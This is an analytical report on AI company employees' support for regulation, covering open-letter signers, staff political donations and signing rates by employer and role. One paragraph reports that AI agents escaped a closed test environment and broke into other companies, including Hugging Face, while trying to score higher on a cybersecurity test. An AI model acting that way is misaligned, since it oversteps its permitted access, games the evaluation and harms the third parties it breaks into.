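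Some signers were wary of the government. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". His colleague Joseph Krisciunas called his own endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their advantage, and distrusted any government's use of such powerful technology.

The signers also disagreed about urgency. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Surraco's comment makes her signature good evidence that she supports binding rules. Only about 6% of signers left a comment, so for most of the others the shared text is the only evidence.

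### Who signed, and with whose approval

The open letter launched with 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, with the rest at smaller AI companies or at firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. A day later, thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gave a total of 1,224 and noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. By early August the letter's website showed 1,324, according to programmer Simon Willison's blog. Because the employers differ so much in size, the company totals cannot show whose staff were most willing to sign.

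akrolsmir's copy of the list gives no method of verification. "Named" is also a loose category, since several people appear under a single name and one OpenAI employee appears as "Roon", his online pseudonym. He said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had preferred the pseudonym.

Most signers had their employer's approval. Anthropic announced its support for the letter on the day of the launch, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI said that the world would probably need to pace AI development at some point and that it hoped to help build the means to do so. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. About three in four of the launch signers worked for one of these two companies.

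Google and Meta were less supportive. Google issued a general statement about developing AI safely (quoted in Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*), and Meta declined to comment. On the day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was full of "doom". Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was making catastrophic risks more likely. That probably took more courage than signing did for an Anthropic employee, whose chief executive had also signed.

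About 24% of the July signers were anonymous at launch, compared with roughly half of the early signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" in February. Staff may give their names more readily when their employer agrees with them. But the February signers were also opposing the Pentagon, which had just shown that it would punish a company for refusing, so fear of the government could explain part of the difference.

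The timing probably helped too. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The letter came out a week later. Anthropic had already called for a way to pause AI development in June, so the idea was older than the incident, but some people who signed in July might not have signed in May. Their alarm may have faded since.

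Critics doubted the companies' motives. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who can delay a model, but ordinary engineers don't have that power. Others suspected large companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller rivals out. If they were right, some staff with shares could have signed partly out of self-interest, though they had little reason to expect a gain from a letter that proposes no particular rule.

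### Softer words and more names

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the signers had been too timid. His clause-by-clause criticism, which thezvi reproduces, starts with the opening statement that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". He considered this an absurdly mild way to describe a technology that many experts think could destroy civilisation. He also objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it treats AI as basically a good thing that needs some extra care.

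Soares also thought that "address emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous. Readers could take it to mean today's security failures, while some signers meant machines that might replace humanity. He called the letter progress, but he would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

In reply, thezvi agreed that Soares's version was better but argued that stronger wording, such as the word "stop", would have driven away many signers, including senior people. The chosen wording let people sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down, and regardless of their views on extinction. Soares read the reference to existing government work on monitoring models as an attempt to cover up how little control anyone had, while thezvi thought it was meant to make the request acceptable to the White House.

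Two letters from 2023 partly support thezvi. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, and none of the most powerful people at the AI companies signed it, according to TIME. Many of them did sign a statement in May that called mitigating the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but proposed no particular measure. If that pattern still held in 2026, the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" might have objected less to the word "extinction" than to the word "stop".

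The comparison is rough, because the letters had different organisers and opinion was changing quickly that spring. Comparing the SB 1047 statement with "Pacing the Frontier" is harder still. The 2026 letter had about ten times as many signers at launch, perhaps partly because its request was vaguer. Anthropic had also grown several times larger, two large employers had endorsed the new letter, and the Hugging Face incident had just frightened people. The increase in signers therefore doesn't show that support for binding rules grew.

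### After October 2026

No major new staff letter seems to have appeared between October and early December 2026, although staff worries apparently grew. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. The article gives no numbers or names, and employees who want to stop training do not necessarily want a law requiring it.

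Meanwhile, the companies' positions changed. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that on 30 November Amodei said the government should be able to halt the development of models too powerful to contain. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. An Anthropic employee who signed a letter supporting a government power to halt development would now be agreeing with the chief executive, so signing would carry less personal risk than it did for Google DeepMind or OpenAI staff who signed in support of SB 1047 in 2024.

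Staff could still disagree with the company about how strong the government's power to halt a model should be. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* criticises the draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Under the draft, an order to halt a model would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. The draft would also cancel most of the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. An employee who wanted the power to be easier to use, or wanted to keep Illinois's audits, would be asking for more than their employer does.

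## Where have staff sent their own political donations?

Staff at frontier AI companies who gave money in the 2026 elections mostly backed candidates and groups that want tighter rules for AI. The one very large exception was a $25 million donation from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife to a group that opposes state AI laws. A few people supplied most of the money, and ordinary donors were rare. About 1% of Anthropic's employees gave to either of the two candidates best known for AI regulation, and the share at OpenAI was probably lower.

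The two candidates were Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan, and Scott Wiener, who ran in San Francisco. Bores was the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53.

### What federal records show and miss

Federal campaigns and political committees report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Once a person's gifts add up to $200, the FEC publishes the donor's name, occupation and employer, along with the amount and recipient of each gift. Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, runs a tracker that sorts these records by company, based on the employer names in the filings (*About This Tracker*).

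Some of those employer names are wrong. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* mentions $17,500 in gifts that list OpenAI as the employer of someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024. The tracker also lists $14,000 in gifts to Bores from one Google researcher, twice the legal limit, so it may count some gifts twice or include money that the campaign had to return. The FEC is unlikely to resolve many such problems because four of its six seats are vacant (Shultz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*).

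How much a person can give depends on the recipient. A candidate's campaign can accept up to $3,500 from each donor for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, and the candidate decides how to spend it. A super PAC can accept unlimited sums, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Anthropic also has a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC, which can give to candidates directly. Its money comes from employees, who can give up to $5,000 each. OpenAI has no employee-funded committee and has made no donations to super PACs, according to its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*.

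Nonprofit advocacy groups can spend money on politics without naming their donors, and each of the two main AI super PAC networks has one. Between April and June 2026, one of these nonprofits, Public First Action, moved nearly $10 million to an allied super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The FEC filings show that transfer but not the original donors. Brad Carson, who helps run Public First Action's network, says employees of OpenAI and Google are among the nonprofit's donors, so the public figures for staff giving are too low by an unknown amount.

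Federal records also leave out state elections. Beale (2026) reports in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* that Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and committees while the state's lawmakers were considering AI safety rules. A search by employer also misses gifts in a spouse's name, such as the half of the Brockmans' $25 million that came from Anna Brockman.

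### Two networks that both say they want regulation

Leading the Future, the larger network, launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing from Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others, according to Fortune (2025). It wants one national framework for AI to replace the growing number of state laws. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) quotes the network opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and its spokesman calling for a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". Its main super PAC had raised $75.8 million by the end of June, a third of it from the Brockmans.

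Public First supports candidates from both parties who want safeguards on AI. Carson, a former Democratic congressman, set it up to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Transformer. That makes the network look like a company project, but Carson rejects that description. He told Fortune (2026) that the network had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic first contributed $20 million.

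Staff also gave to two smaller super PACs, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance. Dream NYC supported Bores. Guardrails Alliance supports tighter rules for frontier AI companies and was founded partly in response to Brockman's spending. In October it launched a campaign against candidates from both parties who had AI industry backing, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026).

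The networks focused mainly on Bores's race, spending $21.3 million for or against him out of a total of $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher in June, but candidates backed by the main AI super PACs had almost always won by the end of September, according to New York Times figures in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*.

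### Seven people and most of Anthropic's money

By 17 October, after the third-quarter filings, Transformer had recorded $5.29 million in political gifts from Anthropic employees. Seven people gave $4.15 million of that, or 78%, to four super PACs that favour AI safeguards.

Six of the seven gave a combined $3.15 million to Public First. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave $999,900. Shauna Kravec, Jan Leike and Nicholas Joseph gave between $250,000 and $500,000 each. The seventh, the machine learning researcher Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC. The headline total therefore mostly reflects these seven people's donations and is weak evidence of how the other 5,300 or so employees give. All employees' direct gifts to candidates and gifts to AnthroPAC together came to about $1.1 million.

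OpenAI's total is even less representative, because Brockman's gift to Leading the Future made up $12.5 million of the $12.6 million that Transformer listed from its staff in early June. His colleagues' gifts came to about $104,000, nearly all of it for Bores and Wiener. A month later, a few larger gifts from OpenAI researchers became public. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that and another $200,000 to Dream NYC.

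Google DeepMind shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, including a single $250,000 gift to Public First from Kate Woolverton, a software engineer. These figures come from *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), an analysis of filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

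Direct gifts to candidates are more evenly spread because the law caps them. The median Anthropic donor had given $6,500 directly to campaigns by the end of March, according to Transformer. Pay packages at AI companies are often in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some staff have also sold shares. Someone who earns $700,000 a year can give a candidate the legal maximum with 1% of their pay. The money is a small sacrifice, but the gift also puts their name and employer on a public list.

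Google and SpaceX staff gave millions of dollars directly to campaigns in 2024, as Transformer points out, but those companies have far more employees and the gifts focused less on rules for their own industry. AnthroPAC raised more than $275,000 between April and June 2026. That is more than the equivalent committees at Google and Amazon raised in recent quarters, according to a Politico reporter quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*.

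### How many employees gave?

The tracker shows 80 contributions from Anthropic staff to Bores. Eighty contributions cannot come from more than 80 people, and Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so at most

80 ÷ 5,300 = 1.5%

of them gave to him.

The true share is lower because many donors gave once for the primary and once for the general election. The 80 contributions came from 47 people, or 0.9% of the workforce, and 30 of them gave the full $7,000. The 69 contributions to Wiener came from 39 people. Twenty-nine people gave to both men, so 57 people, or 1.1% of the workforce, gave to at least one.

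These percentages somewhat understate how willing staff were to give. Anthropic was growing quickly and had fewer employees before Bores's June primary than in September. Its headcount also includes people outside the United States, and US law bars foreign citizens from donating unless they are permanent residents. If only 3,000 employees could have given to Bores, the 47 donors would still be a small minority, at 1.6%.

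In the table, the Anthropic figures to October and the Google figures come from Transformer, with repeated names counted once. The other two rows come from Mission Local.

| Employer and period | Donors to Bores | Total to Bores | Donors to Wiener | Total to Wiener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to 17 October 2026 | 47 | $263,000 | 39 | $202,199 |
| Anthropic, to June 2026 | 45 | $254,000 | 34 | $200,000 |
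| OpenAI, to June 2026 | 16 | $86,000 | 17 | $93,000 |
| Google, to 4 June 2026 | 18 | $73,800 | 28 | $80,151 |

Anthropic employees were at least twice as likely as OpenAI employees to give to Bores. Anthropic's 45 donors made up about 0.8% of its staff. OpenAI's 16 donors over the same period would be 0.4% of its staff if it employs 4,000 people, or about 0.2% if it employs 10,000. Donors gave similar amounts on average, $5,600 at Anthropic and $5,400 at OpenAI, so the gap in total donations comes from the number of donors.

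A percentage for Google would mean little, because most of its employees don't work on AI models and there is no reliable headcount for Google DeepMind. Mission Local found only four DeepMind employees who had given to Wiener. Daily Caller News Foundation reported that xAI employees gave a total of $1,641 to federal politics between April and June.

Many more people gave to AnthroPAC than to either candidate. Around 150 employees, or just under 3%, had done so by October, including recruiters, accountants and sales managers. But a gift to AnthroPAC is poor evidence of support for regulation. The committee exists to give Anthropic's staff a collective voice in Washington, and it sent 55% of its contributions to Republicans and 45% to Democrats. Someone could give to it simply because they want their company to have influential allies. Including AnthroPAC donors, roughly 180 Anthropic employees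 appear in the tracker, about 3.4% of the workforce.

The other 96% or more may favour regulation, oppose it or have no opinion. Most people who care about an issue never donate to a congressional candidate.

### Did the donors want regulation?

Of Wiener's 39 Anthropic donors, 29 also gave to Bores, who was running in Manhattan. Few of them can have cared much about Manhattan's local problems. To an AI researcher, the most obvious similarity between the two candidates was that each had written a law for frontier AI companies. Some donors may still have had other reasons for giving, especially to Wiener. He represented San Francisco in the state senate and is well known there for his housing laws, and many Anthropic and OpenAI staff live in or near his district.

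Party loyalty explains some of the giving. Staff at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI gave $2.02 million to Democrats and $274,000 to Republicans between April and June, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The exact figures are uncertain, because the outlet's $1.6 million total for Anthropic is too small to include all the gifts its staff made to Public First that quarter. Staff still clearly leaned towards Democrats, but that can't explain why they chose Bores, who was competing against other Democrats. Two Anthropic employees also gave a combined $105,000 to Defending Our Values, the Public First super PAC that supports Republicans, which suggests that AI policy mattered more to them than party.

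Other donors may have followed their employer. Anthropic and its chief executive both funded Public First's network, so employees who gave to Bores were on the same side as their bosses. OpenAI's president was the best-known funder of the campaign against Bores, yet 16 OpenAI employees gave to Bores under their own names. Each of those gifts is better evidence of personal conviction than a similar gift from an Anthropic employee.

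The risk at OpenAI may have been modest, however. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff in a February memo that they could "express their ideological beliefs" through donations (Gold, 2026, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors were hard to replace and presumably had secure jobs. Staff pressure may also have changed Brockman's behaviour. He wrote in an internal message in September that Leading the Future had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife had no plans to give it more money.

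Organised appeals probably raised the number of donors. Public threads on LessWrong urged readers to support Bores and Wiener, and Transformer found that people at AI safety nonprofits gave to the same candidates. Many of these donors belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to give where they expect their money to do the most good. The gifts can still be sincere, since readers who disagreed could ignore the appeals, but the count of 57 Anthropic donors partly reflects how many staff belong to one well-connected community. A researcher who wanted the same laws but never read LessWrong would have been less likely to give.

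Some gifts may be meant to win access to politicians. In April, while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Trump administration, the wife of its co-founder Tom Brown began giving the maximum amount to a series of Republican candidates. Shultz found no earlier federal donations from her. The Wall Street Journal reported that the couple wanted to build relationships in Washington. Those gifts would be weak evidence of their views on AI rules.

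In Transformer's lists for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Brockman is the only employee who gave to Leading the Future. The lack of other donors, like the lack of a staff letter against SB 1047, is weak evidence of what staff think. The group already had tens of millions of dollars, so it had little need for staff donations. An OpenAI engineer who gave would also have appeared next to Brockman in a public record while colleagues were openly criticising Brockman.

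Even a donor who cared only about AI policy could have wanted any of several policies. A gift to the RAISE Act's author is equally consistent with support for published safety plans and incident reports and with support for licensing. Brockman's gift is also ambiguous, because he wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", and a federal law that replaced state laws could still bind OpenAI. The donations show which side people took in a fight over state laws more clearly than they show how strict a rule those people would accept.

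A few donors have explained what they wanted. Cerón Uribe said that his four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable, as Fearn reports. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in July over its contract with the Pentagon. He told Mission Local that he gave to Wiener partly because few US laws require frontier AI companies to tell the federal government about cybersecurity incidents, which he said Congress should know about.

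## Do employer, team and seniority predict support?

Anthropic's staff have signed letters and given money at higher rates than staff at OpenAI or Google, so employer helps predict public support for restraining AI. The size of the gap is uncertain because the headcounts are uncertain. Team and seniority are harder to assess, because the published names and job titles show who signed but not how many people in similar roles didn't sign.

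### Signature rates by employer

On 28 July 2026, hours after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, the machine learning researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signers at each company by its headcount. thezvi reproduces his results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Signers | Employees, from LinkedIn | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
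| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The letter's signers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI, not to pass a law, so these rates are only a rough proxy for support of binding rules.

Trask's counts of signers are fairly reliable. He searched the letter's website for each company's name, so he may have counted some people twice if they also left a comment. But the totals in akrolsmir's copy of the list from the same day are only slightly lower, and late signers could explain the difference.

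His headcounts are much less reliable, because anyone on LinkedIn can name a company as their employer. The Anthropic figure is close to the 5,300 the company disclosed for the end of September, but the OpenAI figure is more than twice the 4,000 employees Infobae reported. If OpenAI had 4,000 employees, 8.8% of them signed, compared with 10.3% at Anthropic using the company's own headcount. The rate at Anthropic could therefore be three times the rate at OpenAI or only slightly higher.

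Google's rate has a different problem, because the signers include anyone who gave Google as their employer, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, while thezvi takes the headcount to be DeepMind's alone. Excluding signers from the rest of Google would lower the rate, but correcting an inflated LinkedIn headcount would raise it. Even if every Google signer worked at DeepMind, it would match Anthropic's rate only if it had fewer than 2,000 employees, which is implausible.

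Donations suggest that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is real. Anthropic employees were about twice as likely as OpenAI employees to give to Alex Bores, even using the lower estimate of OpenAI's headcount.

### Sorting, persuasion or permission

Anthropic may attract people who already want limits on AI companies. Former OpenAI employees founded it, and some of OpenAI's later critics have joined them. Daniel Ziegler signed "A Right to Warn" as a former OpenAI employee, and akrolsmir's list shows him at Anthropic, along with a William Saunders, presumably the former OpenAI researcher who urged California to enact SB 1047. If this sorting explains the gap, the gap should exist among new hires on their first day, appear in an anonymous survey, and change little when a chief executive changes his mind.

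Leaders may also persuade their staff. If so, support should grow with time at the company, and staff should adopt their leader's specific proposals as well as a general worry about AI. The chief executives' proposals in the summer of 2026 differed enough to test this. According to Axios, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release from the start, as an aviation regulator can ground a plane. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. If Anthropic's staff favoured the agency and OpenAI's favoured the forum, persuasion would explain this better than sorting, because few people choose an employer for its views on how to design a regulator.

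Employers can also change what staff do in public without changing what they think. A company's endorsement of a letter makes it safer for staff to sign, and may make it awkward to refuse. If permission or pressure explains the gap between companies, signatures should rise sharply when a company endorses a letter, and the gap should shrink in an anonymous survey.

Employer permission explains at most part of the increase in signatures at OpenAI. Fifteen OpenAI employees backed SB 1047 in 2024, when the company opposed the bill, while 330 signed "Pacing the Frontier" at launch, a letter whose wording OpenAI had partly shaped. But the number at Meta, which did not endorse the letter, rose about as steeply, from three to 62, and the number at Google rose from 19 to 191. The letter's milder request and alarm over the Hugging Face hack could have raised the numbers at every company.

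The share of signers who stayed anonymous doesn't closely follow employer approval either. At launch it was 35% at Google, 24% at Anthropic and 18% at both OpenAI and Meta. Neither Google nor Meta had endorsed the letter. This may have made Google staff feel more exposed, but Meta's signers gave their names as often as OpenAI's did. Perhaps only bold people at Meta signed. Comparing anonymous shares misses employees who were too afraid to sign.

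### What chief executives do to staff politics elsewhere

Studies of other industries can help separate sorting from an employer's influence, because chief executives sometimes leave while most of their staff stay. In *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (2020), Ilona Babenko, Viktar Fedaseyeu and Song Zhang compared political donations by chief executives of US companies with those of their employees. Employees gave almost three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates.

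People with similar politics may cluster at the same company, which could produce this pattern even if chief executives had no influence. The economists therefore looked at what happened when chief executives left, including through retirement or death, which probably had little to do with staff politics. The pattern held around these departures too. This suggests that chief executives influence their staff's donations, but it doesn't show whether employees change their minds or only want to please the boss.

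Employers also try to influence staff openly. About one in four American workers surveyed by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez for his book *Politics at Work* (2018) reported that their employer had tried to involve them in politics. Such efforts could be persuasion, pressure or both, depending on what the employer says and what workers think will happen if they ignore it.

These studies make it plausible that a chief executive who campaigns for regulation raises the number of staff who support it in public. They are weaker evidence of the effect's size at frontier AI companies, where many employees could easily find other work. OpenAI is a partial counterexample, since some of its staff gave to Bores while Greg Brockman, its president but not its chief executive, helped to fund the campaign against him.

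### Which employers backed which bills

Employees risk little by supporting a bill that their company also supports, but almost none were in that position at first with SB 1047. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that no major AI company supported the bill as of mid-August 2024. Google and Meta opposed it strongly. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle serious AI risks because they were matters of national security. Microsoft was officially neutral. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill.

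Anthropic came closest to supporting the bill, but it asked for large changes. As Lovely describes, it objected to the state enforcing safety requirements before any harm had occurred. It wanted developers to write their own safety plans and to share liability if a catastrophe happened partly because a plan fell short of best practice. The company later judged the amended bill good on balance. The Anthropic employees who signed the staff statement that September therefore broadly agreed with their employer, though it had earlier pushed to weaken the bill.

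Some safety staff seem to have wanted more than that. A researcher at a leading company told Lovely that safety colleagues seemed "broadly supportive" of the bill and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". This is one person's impression, and Lovely, who clearly favours the bill, does not name the company. But evidence of a specific team's view of a specific bill is rare, and this suggests that those staff were not just repeating a company's position. Lovely also reports that California's tech workers supported the bill more strongly than Californians overall, but gives no figures.

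The companies split differently over SB 53, the disclosure law that California passed the next year. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it and had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European rules. Both companies spoke favourably of New York's RAISE Act when it became law that December, while still calling for a federal standard. Support for SB 53 from an OpenAI employee would therefore be somewhat better evidence of personal conviction than support from an Anthropic employee, who could back the law without any conflict at work.

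Asking Anthropic's staff about Illinois's SB 315 would be a better test of their independence from their employer than asking about SB 53, because the company's own draft federal bill would override most state laws like SB 315.

By December 2026, general support for regulation had become easy to express almost everywhere. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how leaders of several rival companies called for limits within days of each other. Amodei wrote that the only way to make every company comply was "to mandate it in law". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

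If staff followed their leaders, employer would now predict little about whether a person wants regulation in general, though it might still predict which rules they prefer. But employees still disagree with each other even though their leaders agree. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which relays an Axios report from November, says some employees fear executives will put profits before safety, while others think the companies can fix the problems with their unreleased models. Employees who distrust their executives have a reason to want an outside regulator, even one stricter than their chief executive proposes.

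### What the job titles show

Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" could give a job title, and akrolsmir's copy preserves these titles. Many signers gave none, and many others wrote only "Member of Technical Staff", which at Anthropic or OpenAI can mean a safety researcher, someone who trains new models or an engineer who keeps servers running. The table shows how many named signers at launch gave a more specific title.

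| Employer | Named signers | Gave a specific title | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 405 | 37 | 9% |
| OpenAI | 272 | 80 | 29% |
| Google | 124 | 93 | 75% |
| Meta | 51 | 42 | 82% |

These totals leave out Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI, because their employers' names appear slightly differently on the list.

Only Google and Meta have enough signers with specific titles for a rough breakdown by function. Of the 93 Google signers with such a title, 53 had general research titles, 27 were engineers, seven worked in safety or security, and six did other jobs, such as product management. Of the 42 at Meta, 15 worked in safety or security, 14 were engineers, nine were other researchers, and four did other jobs.

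Judging by their job titles, 36% of Meta's signers appear to work in safety, compared with 8% of Google's. Much of that difference may come from how the two companies word their titles. Neel Nanda, who is known for research on what happens inside AI models, is listed only as a "Staff Research Scientist" at Google. At Meta, the same job might well have had "interpretability" or "safety" in its title.

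The titles of Anthropic's signers are even less informative. Only five mention safety, alignment, interpretability or red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), although the company employs many people who work on these problems. Jan Leike, one of the best-known alignment researchers, gave no title. Counting by title would badly understate how many of Anthropic's signers work on safety.

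Judging by their job titles, 17 of the OpenAI signers work in safety, alignment or preparedness. Another 13 work in pretraining, post-training, reinforcement learning, reasoning or scaling, the teams that make models more capable. Concern about the pace of AI therefore isn't confined to safety staff. The work of these 13 would be the first to slow down if the tools requested in the letter were used.

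Only six signers at Anthropic and three at OpenAI can be identified as sales staff, from titles such as "Account Executive" or "GTM" (go-to-market). People who sell AI may be less supportive because a delayed model gives them less to sell. It's also possible that fewer of them received the letter or that they left out their titles. About 44% of Anthropic's workforce is not technical, so if the letter appealed equally to everyone, the signers without titles should include a good number of sales and other commercial staff.

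No company publishes its headcount by team, so these counts don't show what share of each team signed. Fifteen signers would be 15% of a Meta safety and security workforce of 100, but 3% of a workforce of 500.

If 56% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are technical, it has about 3,000 technical staff. Even if all 533 launch signers were among them, only about 18% of technical staff signed at launch. This is a rough upper limit, and the reasons the others did not sign are unknown.

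### Why leaders signed so prominently

Leaders signed at a much higher rate than staff overall. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists as signatories five Anthropic co-founders (more than half of the founding group) and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had also signed by two days after the launch. So had Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 to run his own company.

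Rank did not predict signing at the top of every company, since Altman, Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, are not among the named launch signers. Altman's missing signature clearly does not mean that he opposed the letter, because his company endorsed it.

Google's titles give some idea of rank further down, because its engineers and researchers rise from plain titles through "Senior" to "Staff", "Principal" and "Distinguished". Of the 84 signers who gave a title of this kind, 20 were at the level of "Staff" or above. Some may have shortened their titles, so the number could be higher, but clearly not only senior people signed. Working out whether senior employees were more likely to sign would require knowing how many Google has at each level.

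Leaders may have signed more often because they had more freedom to speak. A company can punish a junior engineer more easily than its chief scientist, and Zhao signed even though Meta declined to comment on the letter. But that freedom cannot explain much of the difference at Anthropic, where ordinary employees had little reason to fear signing and about nine in ten still did not sign.

The organisers, which Notebookcheck identifies as the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, may also have sought out famous names. They had good reason to recruit people journalists and politicians would recognise, and their list opens with chief scientists, founders and executives, so they evidently thought prominence mattered. thezvi's impression was that recruitment had concentrated on the higher ranks. If so, the high signing rate among leaders partly reflects whom the organisers asked personally,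 and we can't infer anything about an employee's views from a missing signature if nobody asked them to sign.

A more cynical explanation is that leaders want rules that are harder for their rivals to meet. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's November proposals, calling the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", as quoted by VandeHei and Allen. A $5 million audit would be a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue but could ruin one with $10 million. If this motive were important, leaders should favour certification and audits, which cost small companies proportionally more, over limits that mainly slow the most advanced developers.

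Amodei has asked for both. He proposed a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one, which would mainly affect frontier companies. Anthropic had just delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" in a race where rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times. The delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, which is evidence against the idea that his warnings are only a way to burden competitors. But a company that already plans to slow down gains if the law makes its rivals slow down too, so his support could come from both real concern and commercial interest.

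These explanations are hard to separate because leaders differ from other staff in more than rank. Founders have usually worked at the company longer, helped choose its public position and learned more about its unreleased models. An anonymous survey could show whether senior staff still supported binding rules more often when nobody had recruited them and they could answer without risk. If they did, freedom to speak and the organisers' choices could not fully explain the difference.

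### Current and former staff

Former employees were prominent among the signatories of "A Right to Warn" and wrote the August 2024 letter supporting SB 1047. They could no longer be fired for speaking out. Most of the current employees who signed "A Right to Warn" did so anonymously, so current staff may support outside rules more often than their public signatures suggest.

Former staff are a poor guide to how much more common support is in some groups than in others, because those who speak out may have left in distrust, as Saunders and his co-author did. Former employees who are content with their old company have little reason to sign anything. There is no reliable count of everyone who has left OpenAI, so nobody can calculate the share who supported SB 1047.

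The distinction between current and former employees is also less clear when people move between frontier AI companies. Ziegler is a former employee in a study of OpenAI and a current one in a study of Anthropic. If OpenAI's critics often make that move, OpenAI's remaining staff become less supportive of regulation on average and Anthropic's become more so, without anyone changing their mind. Researchers could measure how much of the gap between the companies comes from such moves by surveying staff about where they worked before and why they left.

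## Does owning shares in the company make staff less willing to see it regulated?

Shares give AI company staff a financial reason to oppose laws that would lower their employer's value, but also to support laws that would hurt its rivals more than it. No known study has compared the opinions of staff who own many shares with those of staff who own few. Experiments on voters suggest that even small investments can change political opinions. AI company staff hold far larger stakes, though being able to sell them can also make staff less dependent on their employer.

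### How staff are paid in shares

AI companies pay staff partly in shares or options. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it gains value as the share price rises. Staff earn this pay gradually by staying at the company, which is called vesting and often takes about four years. At Anthropic, new employees have to stay six months before any shares vest, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

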